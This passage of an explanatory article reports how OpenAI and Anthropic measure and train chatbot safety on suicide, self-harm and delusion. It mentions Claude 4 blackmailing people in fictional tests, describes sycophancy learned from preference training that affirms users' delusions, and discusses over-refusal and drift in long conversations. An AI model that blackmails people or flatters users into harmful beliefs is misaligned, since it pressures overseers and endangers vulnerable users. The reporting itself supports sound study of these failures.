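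In tests across several conversations, OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how many failures remain. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless user as dangerous. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that over-caution wasn't a widespread problem.

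Outside assessments are less favourable. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, tested how Claude responds to teenagers, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. It found that Claude supplied crisis resources when users signalled self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but couldn't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to a person who could help. Common Sense Media recommends that teenagers not use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that works with AI companies, points out that chatbots detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways, so a user who switches chatbots can't know what to expect.

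### Gaps in the training

Training can include only a sample of the situations a chatbot will encounter. A developer can correct a bad reply by writing new training examples, but the correction may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed people in fictional test scenarios. Anthropic recalls that it did not know at first what was causing the failures, or which remedies would work beyond the scenarios it had already identified.

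Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models in single-message tests. It rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects, so a developer who checked only for over-refusal would have missed the decline.

### Drift in long conversations

Claude's results are worse in longer conversations. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of simulated conversations on the subject. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 78% of the conversations and Opus 4.1 in 56%. The longer tests are stricter because a grader also considers whether Claude asks useful questions and offers help without being overbearing, so length doesn't explain the whole gap.

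A long conversation can itself cause failures. A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies. If it has agreed five times that a man's pharmacist is behaving suspiciously, a sixth agreement fits the conversation better than an objection.

Anthropic tested whether Claude could recover when a conversation had started badly. It took real conversations between users in distress and older Claude models, which had sometimes mishandled them, and had newer models continue from the middle. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button, so they may not be typical, but they contain the kind of history that invented tests often lack.

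OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. But in May 2026 it reported that further training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The tests may have been different, but the second result suggests that the first missed part of the problem.

### Flattery

Preference training can itself teach a chatbot the harmful habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. People often like to hear that they are right, so they may rate a reply more highly if it agrees with them. If judges prefer the agreeable reply in 73% of comparisons, the reward model's formula gives it a score one point higher than the alternative. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to produce agreeable replies.

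Researchers call this sycophancy. It usually does little damage, as when a chatbot praises a dull poem. But it is dangerous when the man who has stopped taking his medication asks whether he was right to distrust his pharmacist. He may well prefer a reply that agrees with him, and a reward based on his approval would then favour that harmful reply. Safe completions don't automatically solve this, because the helpfulness grader might also reward agreement. The safety grader has to detect the delusion and give the reply a low score.

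In Anthropic's simulated conversations, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. These are relative scores, so they don't show how often the models still flatter people.

The models did much worse when they continued older conversations in which Claude might already have been flattering the user. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, which makes the low figures harder to interpret. It attributes Haiku's better result to training that encouraged the model to disagree with users, though testers sometimes found the disagreement excessive. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which it thinks is probably why Opus scored lower.

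### Rules that conflict

The choice between a warm chatbot and one that argues arises partly because the policy requires both kindness and honesty, which can conflict. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the model should respond empathetically to someone who may be delusional without affirming the delusion. In OpenAI's example, a user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear, says plainly that no outside force can take or insert thoughts, and suggests people he could talk to. Correcting him too quickly might end the conversation before he accepted any help.

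Advice on reducing the risks of drug use creates a similar difficulty. Someone who is going to take a drug anyway may be safer with accurate information, but the same details could encourage or help another user. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 rarely refused harmless requests, but its replies in such cases were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable.

More detailed rules can settle some of these cases, but experts don't always agree on the right answer. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when they rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance as desirable or undesirable. A model trained on the majority view would still give replies that some experts consider harmful.
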